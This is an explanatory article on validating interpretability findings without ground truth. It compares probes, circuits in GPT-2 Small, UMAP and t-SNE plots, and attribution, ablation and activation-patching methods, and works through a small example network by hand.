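# Validating interpretability findings without ground truth: agreement between methods and the limits of expert judgment

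## What is missing when an interpretability finding has no ground truth?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of arithmetic. Automated training on data sets the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the method the trained network applies to an English sentence, and no document describes it. Researchers try to recover that method afterwards, and they publish findings such as "this unit responds to cryptographic keys" or "these parts of the model work out who received the drink".

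Researchers can check most measurement methods against an independently known correct answer, called ground truth. For example, they can try a new thermometer in boiling water, or a new medical test on patients whose diagnosis doctors already know. They usually have no ground truth for the inside of a network trained on ordinary data, so confidence in a finding has to come from other evidence.

### Parts of a network and tools for reading them

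The example here is GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million weights, tiny by present standards, and interpretability researchers study it often. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

GPT-2 Small splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of 768 numbers at each token's position. Its twelve layers update each list in turn by adding to its numbers. The numbers the model computes for a given input are its activations, which change with the input while the model's weights stay fixed. A component is any part that researchers can study or alter separately, such as a neuron, a layer or one of the model's 144 attention heads. Attention heads move information between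 positions. At each position, a head computes how much to draw on, or "attend to", that position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed copy of what they hold in those proportions.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a particular behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's full computation, so it omits part of that computation by design.

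Two tools for reading activations come up everywhere. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations, for instance which of two names has occurred twice. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations in a different vocabulary. Researchers want one because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An encoder $E$ turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z = E(h)$, whose entries are called features, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from it. Training minimizes

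$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes total feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term refers to what a feature means. A person or another language model describes each feature later, by reading passages on which it is active and naming what they have in common.

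### Presence, use and mechanism

Findings about activations differ a good deal in strength, and the same verbs ("encodes", "represents") get attached to all of them.

The weakest claim is that the activations at the end of the Mary sentence contain the information that "John" occurred twice. A probe that correctly reads this information from the activations on new sentences is evidence for the claim. Barez and colleagues also want a comparison with the same kind of probe trained on random labels, because a flexible enough classifier can extract a pattern from almost anything.

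A claim of use is a claim that the model draws on the information when it produces "Mary". To test it, researchers have to intervene by removing or replacing the information and checking whether the output changes. A change shows that something downstream depended on what they altered. An unchanged output is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a redundant pathway may have preserved the behavior.

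Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include use. Harding's criteria require that the system use the information for the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria and objects that tying the definition to one task makes every attribution of a representation less general. Under either definition, the experimenter needs to know whether a result is evidence that the information is present or that the system uses it.

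A claim about mechanism describes how a model uses information, for example, that some heads detect the repetition and others respond by steering attention away from "John". Many different mechanisms could explain why an intervention changes the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask researchers to state the operation a component supposedly performs and derive from it where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. They also ask for separate evidence about how the components depend on one another. They draw a warning from neuroscience, where briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect was a poor guide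 to what the region itself does.

A model can contain information it does not use, and it can use information that a probe reads poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count black squares and rectangles. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations at an object's location with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in activations from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at those locations, yet moving one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is a single model on a toy task, and a linear probe misses information that is encoded nonlinearly, but the results are enough to show that probe accuracy alone cannot establish whether a model uses information.

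Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from associations through interventions to counterfactuals about a particular case. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, they can say that the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred a claim's strength largely from its verbs, which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is a better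 guide to how papers will be read than to how many are wrong.

### Full access and no labels

Anyone can download GPT-2 Small, print its weights and record every activation for the Mary sentence, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. The resulting record is exact, but it contains too many multiplications and additions for anyone to take in, so researchers look for a much shorter description. Even with this access, nothing in the weights or activations indicates which short description is correct. Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program can sometimes check the result against the source code, but a trained network has no source code to check against.

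To score an image classifier, people can label a thousand photographs as cats or dogs and measure the share of the classifier's guesses that match the labels. Scoring a description of a network's internals the same way would require a list of the true role of every head or feature, and nobody has such a list for GPT-2 Small.

Labels on the inputs can't supply the missing ground truth, because they only describe the inputs. For example, a probe can perfectly detect that "John" occurs twice in a sentence without showing what the network does with that information. The expected output can't supply it either, since "Mary" is the right completion however the model arrived at it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that an explanation has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Human-supplied answers bring in assumptions about what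 the model *should* do.

Researchers disagree about whether the missing answer is merely unknown or does not exist. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability has no "true concept labels" and ask instead what a description allows an investigator to do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) denies that a network has a single correct explanation, and Barez and colleagues list whether an objective ground truth exists as an open question for the field. According to *Dead Salmons*, the best explanation depends on the question and the set of candidate explanations. Once a researcher has fixed both, however, the network determines which candidate is best, so the researcher can still get it wrong. Several candidates may also fit the available evidence equally well.

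### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Without ground truth, people may be tempted to accept the explanation that makes the most sense, which confuses plausibility with faithfulness.

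Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which explanations help users without reflecting the model's computation. A system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer. The harm can be serious, however, when someone relies on the explanation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

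People, including experts, also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who could would already understand the model. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to a few assumptions. One is that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, it reasons about them in similar ways. Such tests are better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured in degrees because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

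A plausible explanation for some of GPT-2 Small's errors turned out to fail. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran the model on 300 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind and used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to compare its failures with its successes. The feature that differed most was described in a public catalogue as relating to cryptographic keys, and the description had a quality score of 96 out of 100. The feature was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. The plausible explanation was that the word "keys" activates a computer-security concept, which then interferes with the choice of name.

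Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote down that explanation before they tested it. If it was right, removing the feature's contribution should have corrected some of the answers on the 45 sentences. Instead, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. When they repeated the analysis on five randomly generated sets of sentences, the trouble with "keys" persisted, but this feature ranked first only once. The activations did contain information that predicted failure, but the tests did not support the claim that this feature caused it. Other features might carry the same disturbance, and removing one feature at one layer would miss that.

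### The published circuit for "Mary"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account of how GPT-2 Small handles these sentences, claims to identify the mechanism. It attributes the behavior to 26 attention heads in seven groups, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, then output the one that remains.

In the Mary sentence, the mechanism is supposed to work as follows. At the second "John", several heads detect, by two different routes, that the name has occurred before, and pass on a signal mainly about where it occurred. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use that signal to reduce the attention that later heads, called "name movers", give to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name towards the output. Two other groups of heads complicate this account. Negative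 name movers make the correct name less likely, and Wang and colleagues can only guess why. Backup name movers take over the copying when researchers disable the regular ones.

To test this description, Wang and colleagues first looked at the model's outputs. They measured the gap between its raw scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 in favor of the correct one. The correct name outscored the other in 99.3% of sentences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's success rate of 79.7% reflects a stricter test, in which the very next word had to be the right name. When Wang and colleagues held the attention heads outside the circuit at average values, 87% of the gap remained. They call this closeness "faithfulness", but in a weaker sense than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it only compares the outputs of the circuit and the full model on one family of sentences. A smaller circuit without the backup and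 negative heads came even closer to the full model's score, although it omitted parts that Wang and colleagues had good reason to include.

They therefore added a harder test, completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should hurt both equally. This roughly held for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would produce the largest difference, circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. The account also covers only attention heads. Disabling all the other processing blocks (the multilayer perceptrons) after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task, and their contribution remained unexplained.

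The evidence for the individual roles is better. Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what a name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also predicted that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. When they added a sentence about Mary having a good day, so that both names appeared twice, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Because the prediction could have failed, this result is some evidence for the general strategy, but many different sets of heads could implement that strategy. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without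 the circuit.

Even "name mover" is an interpretation. An online audit of the circuit, *Case Study*, accepts that the weights support the label but notes that a head which copies names in these template sentences may not do so in general. The audit also found no report of how disabling the 26 heads affects other tasks, such as matching verbs to their subjects. If performance on those tasks fell just as much, the heads would look less like a circuit for indirect objects and more like general sentence-processing machinery.

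## What can a UMAP plot of activations show?

Wang and colleagues knew which behavior they wanted to explain before they looked for a circuit. Researchers who don't have a specific behavior in mind often start by plotting activations. They run a model on a few thousand inputs, record the activations at one layer, and draw one dot per input, with similar activations close together. Then they color the dots by a known property of the inputs and look for clusters.

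GPT-2 Small's 768 activations at one position and layer form a point in a 768-dimensional space. A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances between such points, so every plotting method distorts some. The two standard methods are UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) and the older t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding). *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 articles that use one or the other to check that a network is extracting the right features.

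### How UMAP draws its map

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from topology, but the computation is fairly simple. UMAP builds a graph of weighted links between neighboring data points, then arranges that graph in two dimensions.

To build the graph, UMAP finds the $k$ nearest neighbors of each point $x_i$. Let $d(x_i, x_j)$ be the distance between two points and $\rho_i$ the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbor. The link from $x_i$ to its neighbor $x_j$ gets the weight

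$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

The nearest neighbor always has weight 1, and the weights of the others fall off with distance. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for every point so that its $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$, or about 3.9 for the default of 15 neighbors. This discards a good deal of information, because a point in a dense region and a point far from everything else start with the same total weight, and the isolated point has a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbor however far away that neighbor is.

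Each point has its own $\rho$ and $\sigma$, so the link between two points can have a different weight in each direction. UMAP merges weights $a$ and $b$ into $a+b-ab$, so 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6.

The layout phase starts from a rough arrangement computed from the graph and then moves the dots in small steps. Linked dots attract each other in proportion to the weight $w_{ij}$ of their link, and each dot is also subject to repulsion from a random sample of the others. The forces weaken over time until the picture settles. They come from an attempt to match each $w_{ij}$ with a similarity $v_{ij}$ that shrinks as the two dots move apart on the page, by minimizing

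$$\sum_{i,j} \left[ w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}} \right].$$

The left-hand term penalizes linked points that lie far apart, and the right-hand term penalizes unlinked points that lie close together. To save time, UMAP samples pairs of points instead of computing the whole sum. According to Draganov and Dohn, such shortcuts change what UMAP optimizes in practice, and researchers needed several years to work out the actual objective.

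Users mostly adjust two settings. The number of neighbors $k$ sets the scale of the structure shown. Small values bring out fine detail but tend to break the data into pieces, while large values capture broad structure but average out the detail. The minimum distance controls how tightly dots can pack, and McInnes and colleagues consider it essentially aesthetic. When they scattered points uniformly at random through a cube, which gives data with no clusters, UMAP with a small $k$ still drew structure, which they compare to people seeing constellations among the stars.

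The axes of a UMAP plot have no meaning of their own, unlike the axes in principal component analysis (PCA), which are the directions in which the data vary most.

### The t-SNE formulas

t-SNE works with probabilities. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, define the similarity of $x_j$ to $x_i$ as the chance that $x_i$ would pick $x_j$ as its neighbor under a bell curve centered on $x_i$:

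$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of points. The user sets the perplexity, roughly the effective number of neighbors per point and typically between 5 and 50, and t-SNE adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to produce it. The dots $y_i$ on the page have similarities of their own:

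$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE moves the dots to minimize $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. The cost is high when close neighbors end up far apart on the page and low when distant points end up close together, so the method mainly protects local neighborhoods.

The formula for $q_{ij}$ falls off much more slowly with distance than a bell curve does. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a page has too little room to preserve all the distances in high-dimensional data. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in two dimensions. The slower fall-off lets moderately distant points sit much further apart on the page than in the data, so the formula itself creates some of the white space between clusters in a t-SNE plot.

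*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested t-SNE on data whose structure was known. t-SNE drew two clusters at about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other, and the distances it showed between clusters were often meaningless. At a perplexity of 2, it made 500 random points in 100 dimensions look dramatically clustered. UMAP can also hide differences in spread. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026), it drew two clusters at similar sizes and densities although their standard deviations were 10 and 1.

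### Clear clusters from barely separated data

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot can show two tight, well-separated clusters even when the clusters are not well separated in the data.

They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they are hardly separated.

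Suppose the squared distance between any two points is 1 if they belong to the same cluster and 4 if they do not. The distances are then 1 and 2, so the silhouette score is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{101}\approx 10.05$ and $\sqrt{104}\approx 10.20$, and lowers the score to about 0.015. Every point is now almost equally far from every other point, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots for both datasets.

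This happens because adding a constant $C$ to all squared distances multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The similarities stay the same, and so does everything t-SNE computes from them. Bergam and colleagues use this to show that any dataset with clusters has counterparts with the same t-SNE plots and a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. They built such a counterpart for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

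Each point's neighbors are in the same order, from nearest to farthest, in the impostor and the original, so t-SNE preserved some real structure but lost the size of the differences. Ignoring the constant can also be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. A method that cancels this amount may uncover clusters that the noise had hidden. But someone looking at the plot cannot tell whether t-SNE has removed noise or magnified a trivial difference.

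The theorem covers only t-SNE. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and the impostor, the two plots looked qualitatively similar, but the clusters changed position, so UMAP lacks t-SNE's exact invariance. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about UMAP, but it doesn't establish a general result.

t-SNE also handles unusual points badly. Bergam and colleagues prove that no t-SNE plot can show one point as extremely remote from the rest, whatever the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records, while PCA kept most of them apart. Conversely, a few well-placed points can spoil a plot. The language model RoBERTa turns a text into 1,024 numbers, and a t-SNE plot of 2,225 BBC news articles in this form shows clusters by topic. Adding 220 artificial points halved the silhouette score of the articles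 in the plot.

### Plots of trained networks

Draganov and Dohn tested the common practice of judging a network by its plot. They trained an image classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits and plotted the activations of its last convolutional layer at four points during training, using both UMAP and t-SNE. The network classified more than 90% of digits correctly at three of these points and about 70% at the other. Their coworkers picked out the less accurate network about half the time, though it should have been easy to find if separation in the plot tracked the quality of what the network had learned. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time, so the plots carried some information, but too little to rely on. The test was informal, and Draganov and Dohn do not say how many coworkers took part.

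In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025), Nokia researchers used an automatic clustering algorithm to find groups of similar activations in DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals. On one layer near the output, they first used UMAP to reduce the activations to five dimensions, and the algorithm found 1,176 clusters with no clear physical interpretation. Without UMAP, it found 139. These covered fewer samples (about 19,000 instead of 24,000) but were easier to interpret, with groups at the low and high ends of signal quality. The researchers suspect that UMAP had split a continuous cloud of points into pieces. Nobody knows how many clusters the layer has, so neither count can be confirmed, but applying UMAP increased the count more than eightfold.

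The same researchers nevertheless used two-dimensional UMAP plots for their main positive finding. On an earlier layer, clustering without UMAP put nearly everything into one large group, and the plot showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. They take this as a sign that the receiver has learned how signals gradually degrade. The ordering is credible because the signal-to-noise ratio of each simulated input is known and the clustering also found no separate groups. It is less certain that the network learned this ordering, because noise changes the input itself, so even an untrained network might arrange its activations this way.

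### The elephant dispute

Biologists have argued more than anyone else about whether such plots are worth making. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, and routinely plot the results with UMAP or t-SNE to look for cell types. This is much like plotting activations, with genes in place of units and cells in place of inputs.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, consider UMAP plots counterproductive for exploring data. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the full data and again in the plot, and compared the lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 cells. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings in the plots had a correlation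 of at most 0.4 with those in the full data.

In the best-known demonstration from "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics", Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while roughly preserving distances. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did, and sometimes better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but rejected the conclusion. Both scores measure how well a plot preserves distances, which UMAP and t-SNE are not designed to preserve. They instead measured how often a cell's ten nearest neighbors in the plot belong to its own type. The figure was always above 90% for UMAP and t-SNE, and below 62% for the elephant and two-dimensional PCA. More than 15% of the ten were among the cell's true nearest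 neighbors for UMAP and t-SNE, compared with less than 5% for the other two. UMAP and t-SNE also had silhouette scores more than 0.3 higher.

The cell-type labels in this reply came from clustering, which could favor methods that draw clusters, so Lause and colleagues simulated data with known types. Again, only UMAP and t-SNE separated the types.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. In Lause and colleagues' tests, every method kept less than 40% of a cell's true neighbors, which corresponds to a Jaccard distance above 0.75, in line with Chari and Pachter's results. Most of a cell's neighbors in a plot are therefore not its true neighbors, but they are usually cells of the same type. The results do conflict on how well the plot predicts a cell's label. Chari and Pachter's predictions were worse from the plot than from higher-dimensional data, whereas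 Lause and colleagues' were equally good or better. This may be because they used partly different datasets and different numbers of neighbors.

Both sides advise against quantitative analysis of the plots, and Lause and colleagues want researchers to confirm any insight in the original data. The two sides still disagree about whether the plots are a good source of hypotheses. The elephant mixed up cell types that UMAP kept apart, so it does not show that UMAP plots are a bad source. But the field has not settled on how to use them. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include both McInnes and Kobak, still reports "fundamental debates" and a lack of clear guidance for practitioners.

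### A difference the model may not use

If the clusters in a UMAP plot really exist in the activation space, then the layer responds differently to two kinds of input. This is evidence that information is present, which is the weakest of the claims distinguished in the previous section. A probe could have provided the same evidence.

A UMAP plot cannot be evidence that a model uses the information in its activations, because UMAP's only input is the activations themselves, not the weights of later layers or the model's output. Deleting every layer after the plotted one would leave the plot unchanged. Huang and Chang swapped activations in their counting network without effect. If they had plotted those activations and colored them by count, they might well have seen neat clusters that were irrelevant to the network's answer.

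Coloring the dots by whether the model succeeded or failed does not solve the problem. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, any plot that separated the "keys" sentences from the rest would also have separated most of GPT-2 Small's failures from most of its successes. Such a plot would have made the cryptography explanation look convincing, although their intervention did not support it.

A plot without clusters is also weak evidence that information is absent or unused. Ordinary distance gives all 768 numbers equal weight, while later layers may amplify some and ignore others. The plot can therefore hide a small difference that strongly affects the output, and the distances can be dominated by a unit that no later layer uses.

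### Checking a plot

Researchers can easily detect some of these errors by rerunning both methods with new random seeds, other numbers of neighbors and subsets of the data. Both methods involve randomness, so even the same data can produce different plots, and a cluster that appears only under some settings deserves little trust. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points arranged in a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, three of the five plots contained breaks that the loop does not have, while at 50 all five looked the same.

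A cluster that persists across plots may still be an artifact. McInnes and colleagues found UMAP considerably more stable than t-SNE when they plotted subsets of a large dataset, but a stable plot can still omit structure in the data. Draganov and Dohn ran UMAP and PCA on a flat sheet of points, then on the same sheet with a line of points sticking out of it. Adding the line changed the PCA result but left the UMAP plot much the same.

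Researchers can measure how well a UMAP plot preserves neighborhoods. Two standard scores are trustworthiness, which is high when neighbors in the plot are also neighbors in the data, and continuity, which is high when neighbors in the data stay close in the plot. An average score can hide a badly distorted region, so Sankaran and colleagues provide software that estimates the stretching around each point and flags neighborhoods that the plot has split up.

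When expected clusters are missing from a UMAP plot, they may have been lost either in building the neighbor graph or in drawing the layout. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) checks the graph before the layout is drawn, using precision and recall. A point's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label, and its recall is based on the share of same-label points it links to. If a point has links of weight 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and one of the weaker links leads to a different label, its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Clusters that are absent from the graph cannot reappear in the layout, but if the graph contains them and the plot does not, they were lost in the layout phase.

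Clusters seen in a UMAP plot should also appear when a clustering algorithm is run on the original activations. However, Chari and Pachter point out that common software packages give the same neighbor graph to UMAP and the clustering algorithm, so an error in the graph will appear in both results. The algorithm may also miss real clusters, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions. When Tuononen and colleagues applied their clustering algorithm to raw activations, it left every sample unclustered.

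None of these checks shows whether the network *learned* the clusters. To test that, a researcher can plot the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, using the same inputs and settings. Training isn't needed to explain clusters that appear in both plots. They may come from the inputs alone, since McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP grouped similar digits into distinct clumps when run on the raw pixels of MNIST. This may be why Draganov and Dohn's coworkers had such trouble finding the worse network. A formal statistical test with the untrained network as its null model can replace the comparison by eye. Even clusters that appear only after training may not affect the model's answer, and testing whether they do requires methods that involve the output.

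## What do attribution, ablation and patching each measure?

Three families of methods relate a model's components to its output. Attribution scores how much each component contributes to the output, usually using gradients. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In both cases, the researcher then measures how much the output changes.

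All three give every component a number, and researchers tend to call that number its importance. But the numbers measure different things, and they can differ completely even when nobody has made a mistake. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why. It has three units, and its output is

$$y = \min(1,\ h_1 + h_2).$$

The output rises with the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ until it reaches 1, then stays there, and it does not depend on $h_3$. A "clean" input gives the activations (1, 1, 10) and the output 1. A "corrupted" input, the usual name for a comparison input that lacks the property of interest, gives (0, 0, 0) and the output 0. The network behaves like an OR gate because either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone is enough to produce the full output.

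### Attribution

The gradient $\partial y/\partial h_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $h_i$ changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the activation:

$$h_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}.$$

In the clean run $h_1 + h_2$ is 2, far above the ceiling, so a slight change in $h_1$ doesn't affect the output. The gradient and score of $h_1$ are therefore both 0.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $h'$ to the actual activations $h$:

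$$(h_i - h'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\big(h' + \alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

With the corrupted activations as the baseline, $h_1 + h_2$ equals $2\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, so the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, which gives $h_1$ a score of 0.5. Similarly, $h_2$ scores 0.5 and $h_3$ scores 0. The three scores add up to 1, exactly the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. This property, called completeness, makes each score a share of a total, and $h_1$ gets half because the output depends on $h_2$ in the same way.

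The shares depend on the baseline. If the line starts from (0, 1, 0), the output is already 1 at the start, the gradient is 0 along the whole line, and the score of $h_1$ falls from 0.5 to 0. Inputs have conventional baselines, such as a black image or an all-zero word vector. The same formula works for units inside a network, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the theory to them, but an internal unit has no obvious neutral value.

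### Ablation

To ablate a unit, a researcher replaces its activation with some value $r$ and records the loss:

$$y(h) - y(h_i \leftarrow r).$$

Zero ablation sets $r$ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average value over a dataset. Resampling ablation sets it to the unit's value on another input, and is typically repeated over many randomly chosen inputs.

Setting $h_1$ to 0 in the clean run leaves the output at $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so the loss is 0. Replacing $h_1$ with any other value between 0 and 1 doesn't change the output either, because $h_2$ alone keeps it at its maximum.

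Ablating $h_1$ and $h_2$ together gives different results with zero ablation and mean ablation. Setting both units to zero drops the output from 1 to 0. If the dataset has equal numbers of clean and corrupted inputs, each unit's average is 0.5, so setting both units to their averages gives $\min(1, 0.5+0.5) = 1$, and the output doesn't change. Someone who used only mean ablation would conclude that neither unit matters, alone or together.

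### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching takes its replacement value from a second input chosen for the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behavior breaks. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of it returns:

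$$\text{noising: } y(h^{\text{clean}}) - y(h^{\text{clean}},\ h_i \leftarrow h_i^{\text{corr}})$$

$$\text{denoising: } y(h^{\text{corr}},\ h_i \leftarrow h_i^{\text{clean}}) - y(h^{\text{corr}})$$

Noising $h_1$ has an effect of 0, because $h_2$ still holds its clean value. Denoising $h_1$ has an effect of 1, because one active unit is enough for the full output. Noising therefore tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior.

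In an AND gate the results swap. Let $y = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, with the same two inputs. The clean output is again 1 and the corrupted output 0, but now both units must be active to produce an output of 1. Noising $h_1$ therefore reduces the output from 1 to 0, while denoising $h_1$ alone leaves it at 0.

| Method | What it measures for $h_1$ | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, clean run | Effect of a slight change, scaled by the activation | 0 | 1 |
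| Integrated gradients, corrupted baseline | Share of the difference between the two outputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero ablation, clean run | Loss when $h_1$ alone is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, clean run | Loss when $h_1$ alone is average | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noising | Loss when $h_1$ alone is corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising | Gain when $h_1$ alone is clean | 1 | 0 |

Every number in the table is correct. Integrated gradients cannot tell the two networks apart, while noising and denoising together can.

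The unit $h_3$ scores 0 in every row for both networks, but it would dominate a UMAP plot. The clean and corrupted activations are $\sqrt{102} \approx 10.1$ apart, and $h_3$ accounts for 98% of the squared distance. Without $h_3$, they would be only 1.4 apart.

In a deeper network, a successful denoising patch does not show that the patched component can produce the behavior alone, because the copied activation already depends on the outputs of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising only the neuron restores "Prize", even though the neuron could not have produced it without the head.

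### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which becomes expensive when there are millions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one gradient computation. For denoising, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_i^{\text{corr}})\cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\bigg|_{\text{corr}} .$$

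Multiplying the output's gradient with respect to an activation by the change in that activation gives a first-order Taylor approximation to the patching effect. The approximation assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate until the activation reaches its new value. Gradient times input approximates the effect of zero ablation in the same way.

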